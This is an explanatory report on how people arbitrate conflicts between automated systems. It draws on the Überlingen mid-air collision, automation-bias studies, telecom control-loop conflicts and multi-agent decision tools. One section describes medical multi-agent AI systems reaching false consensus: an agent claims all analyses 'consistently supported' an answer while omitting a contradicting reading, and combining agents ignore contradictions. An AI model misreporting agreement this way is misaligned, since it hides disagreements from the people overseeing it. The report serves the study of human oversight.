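# How people decide disputes between AI systems: the information they are given and the risk of rubber-stamping

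## Background: when a person must decide between conflicting systems

Automated systems increasingly work side by side, and sometimes two of them give conflicting answers or take conflicting actions. A designer can let one system outrank the other, let the two negotiate, or pass the decision to a person. Whether passing it to a person is the cautious choice depends on what that person can see, how much time is left, and whether they examine the case or merely confirm what a machine recommends. Aviation had this problem long before AI did, and the recorders on two aircraft captured one case almost second by second.

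### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died. The Swiss air traffic control centre in Zurich was handling both flights, and both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of equipment on the ground. A TCAS unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how long remains until the closest approach. At cruising height, it sounds a "traffic" warning when 48 seconds remain and issues a resolution advisory, a spoken command to climb or descend, when 35 seconds remain. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

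The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German federal bureau that investigates air accidents. Both aircraft were flying level at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 | Controller in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | The pilot in command calls for a descent while the controller is still speaking | Begins an eight-second call to the Tupolev: descend to 35,000 feet, expedite, crossing traffic |
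| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down | Finishes the call |
| 21:34:58 to 21:34:59 | The pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down | Copilot: "It says climb." Pilot in command: "He is guiding us down." | |
| 21:35:00 | | | An acoustic conflict alarm sounds; nobody in the room hears it |
| 21:35:03 | | The crew acknowledges the order | Repeats the order, then places the other aircraft at 2 o'clock; it is at 10 o'clock |
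| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | Still descending | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew radios "TCAS descent" | No reaction | Misses the message |
| 21:35:24 | Still descending | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot again says that it says climb | The radar picture shows the Boeing's descent for the first time |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

Either instruction would probably have been enough on its own. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first two TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU also judged that the controller's order, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people, because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and both descended.

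The controller did not know there was a conflict to decide. He had seen two aircraft at the same height, ordered one down, watched it begin to descend and turned to his other screen. TCAS units did not send their advisories to the ground automatically, so a controller learned of one only when a pilot reported it. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, as soon as the frequency was free. At that moment a delayed Airbus was calling on a second frequency, which the controller was working from the next desk. The radar refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the impact.

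Several other safeguards were missing that night. Technicians were reworking the control centre's systems and had put the radar into a fallback mode without the visual conflict alarm, which normally gives about two minutes' notice. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose alarm went off at 21:33:24, tried eleven times to telephone the Zurich controller but never reached him. His colleague on the shift was resting in a lounge, a practice management had tolerated for years. BFU therefore blamed staffing and contradictory regulations as well as the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's response to it.

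The Tupolev's pilot in command, an instructor in the right-hand seat, was the person who faced the contradiction. He heard the controller's order and the TCAS "climb" command at practically the same time, and within seconds he followed the controller. The BFU gives possible reasons but does not choose among them. He may have trusted controllers, or had reservations about letting TCAS overrule one. He may also not have known the system well enough to realise that it would normally have given the other aircraft the opposite command. The Tupolev's flight manual was little help, because it ranked air traffic control instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision but elsewhere prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory.

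The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, responded with a rule on which instruction takes priority. It wrote to its member states in August 2002 and changed its procedures the following year. Under ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003), pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory, and must tell the controller as soon as their workload permits. ICAO (2002) cited training objectives from 1997 under which pilots with conflicting instructions should already have been following the advisory. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes an earlier near-collision, over Japan in January 2001, in which, as at Überlingen, a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory and an aircraft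 manoeuvred against the advisory. The British version of the rule, in the Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also binds the controller, who must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

BFU supported a strict rule, arguing that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS can give and that checking with the controller could use up the time needed for the manoeuvre. This seems right for a dispute that lasts half a minute, because a person who knows less than the systems can add little except delay. The crew may still disregard an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. However, the rule did not change what the controller could see. In 2003, ICAO still listed the automatic transmission of advisories to the ground as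 a matter to investigate.

### Arbitrators and reviewers

In this report, an agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. A dispute arises when two systems produce incompatible answers, plans or actions. Escalation means passing a decision from an automated system to a person. The arbitrator is the person who decides an escalated dispute, and the context package is the information they receive along with the decision.

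Described this way, Überlingen was a dispute that was never escalated. The controller had the authority and the radio to settle it, but no mechanism told him it existed. The Tupolev's commander became the arbitrator by accident. He had two voices and a small display to go on, and he lacked the fact he most needed, that the Boeing had received the command to descend. The case is only a partial model for disputes between AI systems, because one of the two parties was a human controller and TCAS follows fixed logic that its designers can inspect. But the difficulty of getting the right facts to the right person in time does not depend on either feature.

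A reviewer approves or rejects a single automated recommendation, such as paying an invoice or shutting down an engine. No second system objects, so nothing in the situation signals that the recommendation might be wrong, and a reviewer who has doubts must find the evidence for them. An arbitrator knows from the start that something does not fit, because two systems disagree. But the arbitrator cannot simply say yes, and needs grounds for preferring one position or rejecting both.

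When two systems disagree about a factual question, often one is right and the other wrong, although both can be wrong. When they disagree about what to do, both instructions can be workable. This was the case over Lake Constance, where the danger came from each crew following a different instruction. An arbitrator in such a case has to make sure that everyone acts on the same decision, which may matter more than which decision it is.

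Few studies directly test how people decide disputes between two AI systems. There is much more evidence about reviewers, but it only partly applies to arbitrators.

### Errors in following automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when available evidence shows that it is wrong, or to miss problems that the automation fails to flag. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission, and researchers still use these terms. In an error of commission, the person either doesn't check the advice against other information or follows it despite that information. Recent usage can be looser. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Alberdi (2009) distrusts the word "over-reliance"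 because it can misstate why people err and so lead to remedies, such as more training, that don't address some of the causes.

An early experiment shows both errors. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. According to Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. They had to respond to 100 events over eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

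The aid then failed twelve times, by design. It stayed silent on six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives (65%). Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more events and follow more wrong directives.

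These participants were students using a joystick, but professionals can also trust automation too much. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator test in which virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. They had been reminded beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, and they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency about automation in both experts and novices, especially when manual tasks compete for their attention, and found that simple practice does not overcome it.

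Yet students with the aid did better overall. Skitka reports that they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the others. Both statements can be true because the results depended on whether the aid worked properly. On the 88 events where it did, the aided group got 83.03 right and the unaided group 71.85. Subtracting these figures from the totals shows that, on the twelve events where the aid failed, the aided students got fewer than six right and the unaided students nearly all twelve. The totals alone therefore hide the fact that aided students missed more than half of the events on which the aid failed.

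The six false directives resemble a dispute more than a review in that the screen showed two contradictory indications. The students knew which one was infallible, but they had to notice the contradiction themselves while keeping a target centred. Mostly they either did not notice it or did not act on it.

The opposite error is under-reliance, or rejecting correct automated advice. It gets less attention because it causes fewer spectacular accidents, but distrusting a good system can do as much total damage as trusting a bad one. An override (a human decision against the automated recommendation) may therefore reflect either vigilance or under-reliance, and counting overrides does not distinguish the two.

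Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations without examining them, whether or not they are right. A reviewer who studies every case can still side with the machine when it is wrong, and later experiments on reviewers have tried to separate the causes of this pattern. A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because a flawless reviewer would approve 99% of the recommendations from a system that is right 99 times in 100.

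### Four outcomes, and why accuracy conceals them

When a person decides on a piece of automated advice, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct decision | Wrong decision; a commission error if the person did not check, or had contrary evidence |
| The person overrides it | Wrong decision: under-reliance | Correct decision: the person catches the error |

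Errors of omission fall outside the table, because there the system offers no advice to follow or override.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions, and 80 of them are right. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation yields the right decision. One reviewer approves everything. Another examines the cases and overrides half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones.

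| | Approves everything | Examines the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 80 | 72 |
| Good advice rejected | 0 | 8 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 10 |
| Errors approved | 20 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 82 |

The two reviewers have nearly the same overall accuracy, 80% and 82%, but the first adds nothing to what the system would have done unattended. The second stops ten bad decisions but also makes eight needless refusals, so the net gain is only two correct decisions. Overall accuracy treats wrong approvals and wrong rejections as equally bad, and they seldom are. If approving a bad payment costs ten times as much as refusing a good one, the first reviewer's errors cost 200 units and the second's cost 108.

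The comparison also depends on how often the system is right. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer's accuracy is then *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, while approving everything gives *p*. Examining the cases raises accuracy only if *c*/*r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.8 the threshold is 4, and the careful reviewer, at 0.5/0.1 = 5, is just above it. If the system improves until 90 of its 100 recommendations are right, the threshold rises to 9. The same reviewer now makes 86 correct decisions, where approving everything would give 90, but still halves the number of errors that get through, from ten to five. An organisation that judged its reviewers by accuracy alone would conclude that it should tell them to stop examining cases. For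 some purposes that might be correct, but it depends on how much harm the five errors caught would have done, which accuracy does not measure.

A system's accuracy in disputes can differ from its overall accuracy, because disputes are not a random sample of cases. Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on 64 questions, both be wrong on 4, and disagree on 32, with each right in 16 of those disputes. An arbitrator who always backs the same system, perhaps because of its good overall record, is therefore right in only half the disputes. A perfect arbitrator would raise the total of correct answers from 80 to 96. The arbitrator never sees the remaining four questions, on which both systems give the same wrong answer. If the systems tend to fail on the same questions, there will be more of these shared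 errors and fewer disputes.

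## Telecom networks: control agents that undo each other's work

A mobile network operator may run one program that adjusts antennas to improve coverage, another that cuts power to save energy, and a third that moves users out of busy cells. These programs act on the same equipment, often without any information about each other. *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023), a set of slides from the O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project for radio networks, gives a simple example. One program moves a user out of a crowded cell, another moves the same user back because too many handovers are failing, and the user "ping-pongs" between the two cells. The programs disagree about what to do, as the controller and TCAS did at Überlingen, but neither program has made a factual mistake.

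Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, explain why such disputes arise and how a network could handle them. They work at Huawei, the network testing company Viavi and the University of Oulu. In June 2026 they submitted the text, as individuals, as an internet draft, which is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. The draft expires on 12 December 2026. It is a proposal not backed by experiments, and it does not specify a screen for operators.

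Many of these agents are closed loops, which are programs that repeatedly observe the network, analyse it, decide on a change and carry it out. Some use AI and others follow fixed rules. Janz and colleagues argue that agents come into conflict by acting, not by reasoning. An agent that only monitors and reports can be wrong about the network without causing a conflict, until another agent acts on its report.

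### Five types of conflict

Operators increasingly give agents an intent, which is a desired outcome such as "keep throughput higher than 1 Mbps", and leave the method to the agent. Two intents form a hard contradiction when no plan can satisfy both. Janz and colleagues take an example from *Intent-driven autonomous networks* (2024), by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), in which one intent caps a cell's throughput below 5 Mbps and another requires more than 8 Mbps. The system can refuse one intent, return it to its owner or apply a priority rule. A person deciding this case needs to know who issued each intent and why, and has little need for network measurements.

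In a soft contradiction, meeting one demand makes the other harder to meet, but both may be achievable. The draft's example, from ETSI's *Intent-driven Closed Loops* (2024), is a minimum bandwidth combined with a maximum cost. More bandwidth usually costs more, but it is generally impossible to know beforehand whether both limits can be met. Janz and colleagues consider this the most common type of conflict. Resolving it means deciding how far to meet each demand, so an arbitrator would want to see how much bandwidth is gained for each increase in spending.

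Action and ordering conflicts arise when two agents change the same thing and the result depends on which goes first. Suppose one agent halves a cell's transmission power and another sets it to 20 watts. The cell ends up at 20 watts if the halving comes first and at 10 watts if it comes second. The remedy is to fix the order of the actions. Anyone investigating afterwards needs timestamps accurate enough to reconstruct the order in which they happened.

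In an impact-level conflict, the agents act on different things, but one action cancels the benefit of the other. For example, one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature undoes the improvement. Both agents can record a successful action while coverage stays poor. Janz and colleagues call impact-level conflicts the most difficult type because they happen in the running network and not in any specification.

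The fifth type is a conflict with a standing policy or any constraint that nobody expressed as an intent, such as a built-in rule or a setting an engineer entered by hand. For example, an agent might generate a new traffic policy that contradicts one already in the controller. There is no second agent to negotiate with, so the operator can either restate the constraint as an intent, which lets the system weigh it against others, or decide whether the constraint or the new policy takes precedence. To do either sensibly, they have to find out who set the constraint and whether the reason for it still applies.

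### Conflicts that appear only in operation

Janz and colleagues think that, when choosing a remedy, the type of conflict usually matters less than whether it is visible to anyone who inspects the intents and plans or emerges only when the network tries to satisfy all the intents together. *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides that accompanies the draft, places hard contradictions, ordering conflicts and conflicts with standing policy mostly in the visible group, and soft and impact-level conflicts mostly in the emergent group. Janz, Camacho and colleagues say the emergent group dominates live operation, but they give no counts, so this is expert judgement.

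The type of conflict also affects what a person is told. When a conflict is visible in the plans, software can detect it before anything changes and send both requests to an arbitrator. An emergent conflict may first show up as a service that has stopped meeting its target. The person then receives an alarm about the service, with no indication that two agents are in dispute, and has to discover the dispute before settling it. The Zurich controller was in a similar position because he could see both aircraft but not the conflicting commands.

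### Four correct loops and a failing slice

The draft's main example concerns network slices. A slice is a reserved share of a network with its own performance guarantees. An operator is increasing the capacity of a slice that promises very short delays, and four loops are at work:

- The first manages the upgrade itself.
- The second recalculates routes and queue priorities in the transport network, which connects the radio sites. Its changes take seconds to minutes to settle.
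- The third adjusts the slice's share of resource blocks, the units in which a base station allocates radio capacity. It does this within a fraction of a second.
- The fourth, admission control, decides how many new sessions the slice may accept.

In anticipation of the upgrade, the radio loop takes resource blocks from a neighbouring "donor" slice. Admission control is already accepting sessions up to the new, higher quota, but the transport loop's new queue priorities have not yet taken effect. Until they do, the donor slice misses its latency target, and users at the edge of its coverage get too little throughput. Each loop has worked correctly, so checking the requests one by one would not reveal the conflict, which lies in their timing. Nokia's August 2025 proposal to the mobile standards body 3GPP, *Pseudo-CR on CCL trigger conflicts Coordination NRM*, also lists trigger times among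 the ways control loops can conflict.

Janz and colleagues would have the system page an operator if its other protections failed here. They do not list what the page should contain, but one can work it out from the example. An operator told only that the donor slice has missed its latency target would naturally give the slice its resource blocks back, which might move the shortage to the upgraded slice, because that slice has already accepted extra sessions. The operator could instead wait for the transport loop to finish, temporarily restore the old admission quota, or roll back the whole upgrade.

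To choose among these options, the operator first needs to know which service is suffering, how badly, and who depends on it. Two minutes of poor service may be tolerable for video but not for an ambulance service. Someone who looked only at the upgrade request would miss the affected service, because nobody asked for a change to the donor slice.

The operator also needs to know each loop's goal. Otherwise, the radio loop looks faulty when it takes capacity from an underperforming slice, and the operator may waste time trying to repair a loop that is working properly.

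A list of recent actions with timestamps would show that the radio change came first and the transport change is still pending. To show this, the list must record when a loop issued each change separately from when the change took effect. A log that marks the transport update as "done" when the loop sends it would hide the cause of the problem. An estimate of when the update will take effect would also help, because waiting ten seconds is a good option but waiting several minutes is a poor one.

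Finally, the operator needs to know which earlier state the network can return to and what would happen if it did. Restoring only the radio settings would leave admission control on the higher quota, so a rollback has to cover all the loops involved. It may also disrupt sessions the slice has accepted since the upgrade began, and the operator should see how many there are.

### Why people come in last

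Janz and colleagues recommend a three-part design. The first part is limits on what agents may propose. In the slice example, these include a latency guarantee and a cap on resource blocks for each slice. The second part is a mechanism for choosing among the remaining options, which could be a negotiation, a market or a simple priority rule, depending on the type of conflict. In this example, the mechanism is a calculation that weighs each slice's revenue and exposure to penalties, and selects one plan for both the upgrade and the new sessions.

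In the third part, the system tests the candidate plans on a digital twin, a simulation of the live network, and discards the dangerous ones before making a change. Afterwards, it checks for harm. If it finds any, it restores the last configuration known to work and pages an operator.

One reason for this order is that a conflict is cheaper to resolve early. Janz and colleagues warn that a design which relies mainly on diagnosing conflicts after they occur has "an expensive net". They also expect people to have less opportunity to catch what the design has missed as networks become more autonomous. They describe the rollback and the page as a near-term arrangement, which suggests they expect software to take over more of this step.

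The protections that act before a human is paged may not work as well as the design implies. A digital twin would catch the slice problem only if it reproduced the different speeds of the loops. A twin that calculated the network's state after all four loops had finished would find nothing wrong. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that the fidelity of twins varies and that operators must establish it case by case.

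An automatic rollback also changes the operator's task. By the time they open the message, the donor slice may have recovered and the conditions that caused the conflict may be gone. They still have to decide whether to attempt the upgrade again, and in what order. The live view will look normal, so the context package has to include a record of the network from before the rollback.

People come last in live operation, but before that somebody has to set the limits and decide how heavily to weigh one slice's revenue against another's delays. Janz and colleagues concede that such a formula implicitly includes operational choices. An operator who thinks the system sacrificed the wrong slice may be objecting to the weights, and can't tell unless the package includes them.

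### Speed and the call for human review

Speed is a strong reason to leave people out of the fastest decisions. If the radio loop adjusted its shares five times a second, an operator who took two minutes to read a page and respond would be 600 adjustments behind, and any instruction about a particular adjustment would be out of date. The operator can instead stop a loop, change its limits or restore an earlier state.

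ETSI's specification for closed-loop automation (2021) defines pause points where a loop halts and notifies whoever enabled the pause, which may be a person or another system. The recipient can let the loop continue or stop it. They can also set a time limit and choose whether the loop continues or stops when the limit expires. If the loop continues by default and an operator misses the notification, the outcome is the same as if they had approved the action without looking at it.

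Pausing a loop can also make things worse. In the slice example, pausing the transport loop would prolong the delay that caused the trouble, while pausing admission control might relieve it. An operator who can stop each loop but has no information about how the loops interact could easily stop the wrong one.

In the draft's section on security, however, Janz and colleagues recommend human review of any resolution with operationally significant consequences. They mention known weaknesses of large language models, including invented facts, misplaced confidence and susceptibility to malicious instructions hidden in their input. But they do not define "operationally significant", and their three-part design has no step for the review.

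The two recommendations are compatible if the network sorts decisions by how long they can wait. A capacity upgrade does not have to start within a second, so a person could review the joint plan beforehand and leave the fast adjustments to the loops, within limits. This seems the most sensible reading of the draft, although the draft does not state it explicitly.

However, it would turn the arbitrator into a reviewer, who sees only one recommendation after the calculation has merged the competing demands and the plan has passed the simulation. This hides the disagreement and makes rubber-stamping more likely. The system could reduce the risk by also showing the rejected plans and the service each would have harmed. ETSI's 2021 specification includes an optional function for retrieving the results of such comparisons.

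### What the standards provide for staff

ETSI uses "escalation" to mean a message that one software entity sends to another when it cannot achieve its goal on its own. The message may include the circumstances, previous attempts to solve the problem and other useful context, but none of this is required. The specification does treat human operators as important, and lets them set goals, monitor performance and approve or reject actions. The table compares the escalation message with what the paged operator would need.

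| Information | What ETSI's 2021 specification provides |
|---|---|
| Affected service | An assessment after the change should identify harm and the action responsible, but ETSI left most of the necessary functions to later work |
| Each loop's goal | A machine-readable goal is mandatory; a description that people can read is optional |
| Recent actions and their timing | Loops must log their actions; performance information, such as the expected time of impact, is optional |
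| How to undo the harm | The same assessment should determine this |

Much of the necessary information therefore exists, but the specification does not require a loop's goal to be described in a form that a person can read.

A 3GPP specification that ETSI (2026) published in April comes closer to a context package. When the system detects a conflict, it can report whether the clash is between whole intents, the expectations within them or individual targets, and can recommend solutions. It can also offer alternatives with their expected effects, such as the coverage lost by saving energy. The format for reporting these effects is still undecided.

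Under the 3GPP specification, whoever submits an intent learns only about the effects on their own intents, because customers are not supposed to know about each other's. In the slice example, if the donor slice belonged to another customer, the report on the upgrade would leave out the harm to that slice. The rule is reasonable for customers, but an arbitrator needs a separate view that covers everyone affected.

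In a January study of AI agents for network management, ETSI (2026) distinguishes agents that need approval before critical actions from fully autonomous ones. An agent passes any task beyond its authority to a more capable or supervisory agent. ETSI advises designers to make agents explain their decisions so that people can help resolve conflicts, but does not specify what an explanation should contain. In a blog post about its 2021 specification, ETSI expects the need for human supervision and visibility to diminish as trust in automation grows. Operators could then have less information in the rare cases where they still have to decide.

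Standards for radio networks are less developed. Erdol, Wang and colleagues note in *xApp Distillation* that operators often deploy several control applications in overlapping areas. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for combining radio equipment and software from different vendors, recognises the need to manage conflicts between these applications. But Santos writes in *O-RAN Forensics* that there is still no standard method even for detecting the conflicts. In the O-RAN Software Community's design, the conflict manager sends its guidance to the applications, not to a person.

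People still settle these disputes. Red Hat, a software company, writes that a conflict typically requires human intervention, which it calls a ceiling on autonomy. Red Hat was promoting an automated alternative, so it had a reason to stress the drawbacks of human intervention. It does not describe what staff see when they intervene.

*Autonomy breaks without coordination*, from the telecom industry association TM Forum, describes a demonstration of that alternative in Copenhagen in June 2026. The demonstration checked every proposed action against current commitments before it reached the network. TM Forum envisages that each intent would include its target, constraints, priority, period of validity and acceptable trade-offs. Each agent would declare what it can change and how far the effects could spread. An arbitrator could use nearly all of this information.

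In the demonstration, information about decisions went mainly to another machine. When the system rejects an action, it can send the agent a reason code, the intent or constraint that the action would violate, and the boundaries for an acceptable alternative. The agent then revises its proposal and resubmits it without a human. The system can also log the intents, policies and evidence behind each decision for later audit. TM Forum captions one illustration "Approval of conflicting actions", but its article does not explain who approves them or what they see. The information sent to a rejected agent is thus specified more clearly than what any of these documents requires for a person. A separate draft standard for escalation requests tries to fill this gap.

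## Multi-agent decision tools: which disagreements reach the user

Telecom agents come into conflict by changing the same network, while agents in a decision tool mostly argue about a question, such as whether to launch a product or how to read a scan. A person receives the result, usually has more time than on a live network, and may be involved from the start. But the tool still determines which disagreements the person sees, and some tools obscure a disagreement before anyone can judge it.

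### A graph of reasons

*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes a prototype for company decisions in which the user can intervene at any point. In the main example, finance, marketing, legal and operations agents recommend a staged product launch on a budget of 100 million, and the executive then cuts the budget to 40 million. Some of the agents' conclusions no longer hold, while others are unaffected. If the agents start again, they waste work and may change unrelated conclusions by chance. If the system only adds the new budget to the transcript, nothing ensures that the agents revisit every conclusion that relied on the old budget.

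BoardroomAI therefore stores the discussion as a graph. The nodes include evidence, assumptions, constraints, claims, objections, alternatives, risks and decisions. The links record how one item relates to another. For example, a claim can require a premise, and an objection can contradict the claim or attack the inference behind it. For each conclusion, the system also stores every minimal set of premises sufficient to support it.

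Suppose the agents claim that the launch can reach enough customers through either paid advertising or partnerships with regional firms alone. The budget cut rules out advertising, so the claim loses one of its two supports and the system marks it as weakened. If advertising had been the only support, the system would have marked the claim as stale and called back the relevant specialists. The system then checks whatever depends on the claim, stopping wherever an item's status and supports are unchanged. Legal conclusions that never depended on the budget stay as they were.

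A claim becomes contested, rather than stale, when another claim contradicts it. A majority of agents therefore cannot remove a minority's objection just by disagreeing with it.

### When BoardroomAI asks a person

The agent that moderates the discussion requests human judgement in six situations:

- Two hard constraints conflict, so no option can satisfy both.
- The choice involves a trade-off between values that more evidence would not settle.
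- Two options score almost the same, and a small change in the assumptions would reverse their order.
- Sources contradict each other and the agents cannot reconcile them.
- The user's own instruction is ambiguous.
- The record of what depends on what looks unreliable.

BoardroomAI first discards options that break a hard constraint. It then scores each remaining option by multiplying how well it meets each criterion by a weight the user has approved, adding up the results, and subtracting the losses expected from the option's risks. The agents' votes do not enter the score. To illustrate a near tie, leaving risks aside, suppose option A scores 0.8 for speed and 0.4 for reputation, and option B scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, both total 0.60. If speed has a weight of 0.55 and reputation 0.45, A wins by 0.62 to 0.59. If those weights are swapped, B wins by 0.61 to 0.58. More research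 into the options might not help, because the agents may agree on all four scores. The person has to say how much speed matters, and needs to know that this choice decides the outcome.

An objection can be open, answered, accepted as a remaining concern, rejected for a stated reason, or deferred by a human. Only a human can defer a mandatory value judgement. The discussion may end only when no stale item supports the recommendation, every hard constraint is resolved, no mandatory question to the user is still open, and each objection is answered, accepted or deferred. The system must also meet its evidence and budget thresholds. Otherwise, it abstains or returns the decision as unresolved.

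This is a better stopping rule than a fixed number of rounds or a majority vote, but it leaves the agents considerable discretion. They can close a factual objection by answering it, and the minority report accompanying the recommendation covers only objections that are open or accepted as remaining concerns. The user may therefore never notice a sound objection that an agent closed with a poor answer.

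### What the tests measured

Manivannan first tested the updating mechanism on 600 artificial graphs with between 64 and 512 nodes. In each graph, a program invalidated one or two items, and the mechanism had to find everything that changed as a result. It matched a full recalculation in all 600 cases while inspecting an average of 14.59% of the nodes. A simpler method, which treats everything downstream of a change as affected, inspected 59.78%, and most of what it flagged had not changed.

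These graphs were complete, but a graph that a language model builds from a discussion may be missing links. When Manivannan randomly deleted 10% of the links and switched off the fallback to a full restart, the system found 90.55% of the affected items on average, but the exact set in only 60.42% of cases. With 30% of the links missing, it found the exact set in 23.75%. An item that a missing link should have reached gets no warning, so the user would see a conclusion marked as active even though it rests on a withdrawn premise.

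The second test used language model agents on 12 invented company decisions, each with four options and a hidden change that altered which was best. When the agents reconsidered everything, they reached a valid new decision every time. When the system called back only the affected specialists, it identified the affected items without error but reached a decision in only six cases and abstained in the other six. The agent responsible for the final recommendation received the parts that had changed, but not enough of the unchanged constraints and criteria to choose between the options.

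A human arbitrator could easily receive the same inadequate context. A list of changes is short and convenient, but a person also needs to know which constraints still apply before deciding. Manivannan proposes adding the active constraints, the criteria and their weights, the case for each surviving option, unresolved objections and risks, and the evidence needed to check the claims. Neither test evaluated this larger set of information.

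No users took part in either test; a program applied the interventions. Neither test measured whether the six triggers send the right questions to a person. Manivannan plans a study with people that will mainly measure whether they understand what changed, what did not, and why.

### The asymmetric skull

BoardroomAI can escalate only the contradictions it detects. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which agents play doctors, discuss a case and produce a joint answer. One of its examples, from a set of difficult exam questions, is about how to describe an asymmetry involving the sphenoid, a bone behind the eyes, and the occiput, at the back of the skull.

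Three agents answered independently. The first and third argued that the sphenoid had rotated to the right, because its greater wing appeared further out on the right side. The second argued that the same sign meant it had rotated to the left. These readings can't both be correct, but all three agents chose option F. When the first agent reviewed the discussion, it wrote that all the analyses consistently supported F, and repeated its own reading without mentioning the opposing one. The system's final answer was F, but the correct answer was A.

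A trigger based on final answers would never escalate this case. It would receive F, F and F, the same input as if three agents had reached a correct diagnosis for sound reasons. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority would make no difference. In this system, ColaCare, the discussion also ends when the reviewing agents agree, so the false consensus leaves no later chance to find the contradiction.

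In the background section's example of two independent systems, the arbitrator never saw the questions on which both systems gave the same wrong answer. The skull case suggests that some of these errors can be detected, because the agents gave the same answer for different reasons. The person would need the original question, the sign in dispute, both readings and a reliable reference on how the bone moves. They would also need all the answer options, since choosing either agent's position would lead to F.

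Zhu and colleagues looked for such failures in 14,400 cases, in which six multi-agent systems each answered 100 questions for each of 24 combinations of dataset and language model. A separate AI auditor read the discussions at set points without interfering. It found unresolved conflicts, the category that includes the skull, in 9.33% of cases. In 5.48%, it found that the agent combining the opinions had ignored a contradiction between the arguments. In one of these, three specialists chose the same wrong answer using incompatible rules for classifying lymph nodes, and the combining agent described the differences as a matter of terminology. The two categories can overlap, and the first also includes conflicts between agents who chose different answers, so neither percentage is an exact rate of cases like the skull.

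Ignored contradictions were much more common in longer discussions. The auditor found them in 3.39% of the 4,802 first-round summaries, 53.23% of the 310 second-round summaries and 69.79% of the 96 third-round summaries. The later percentages come from far fewer summaries, and they describe the hardest cases, because discussions usually continue only when the agents have failed to agree. These are also the cases where a person would be most useful.

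The auditor could itself trigger escalation, but about a quarter of its alarms would be false if the results of an expert check held in use. Medical experts checked 200 of its positive findings and 200 of its negative ones, spread over ten types of failure. By majority vote, they rejected 48 of the positive findings and found six missed failures among the negative ones.

### Comparing the agents' reasons

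Measuring how similar the agents' explanations are takes fewer resources. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes rules for content moderation that use both the explanations and the conclusions. If the agents give similar explanations but disagree on whether to remove a post, the system sends the post to a person, because the agents probably weigh shared considerations differently. If both their explanations and their conclusions differ, the system first looks for more context. If their conclusions match, it accepts the answer automatically and keeps any differing explanations on file.

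The method has some support in moderation. Wawer and Chudziak (*Knowing When to Escalate*, 2026) had five agents with different priorities judge 1,000 comments, and tested how well the pattern of agreement identified the comments that had most divided human annotators. The pattern scored 0.59 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed items and false alarms, compared with 0.50 for a method that used only the spread of votes. Human annotators disagreed least about the comments on which the agents reached the same conclusion through different reasoning, which supports accepting those automatically. The study did not include professional moderators.

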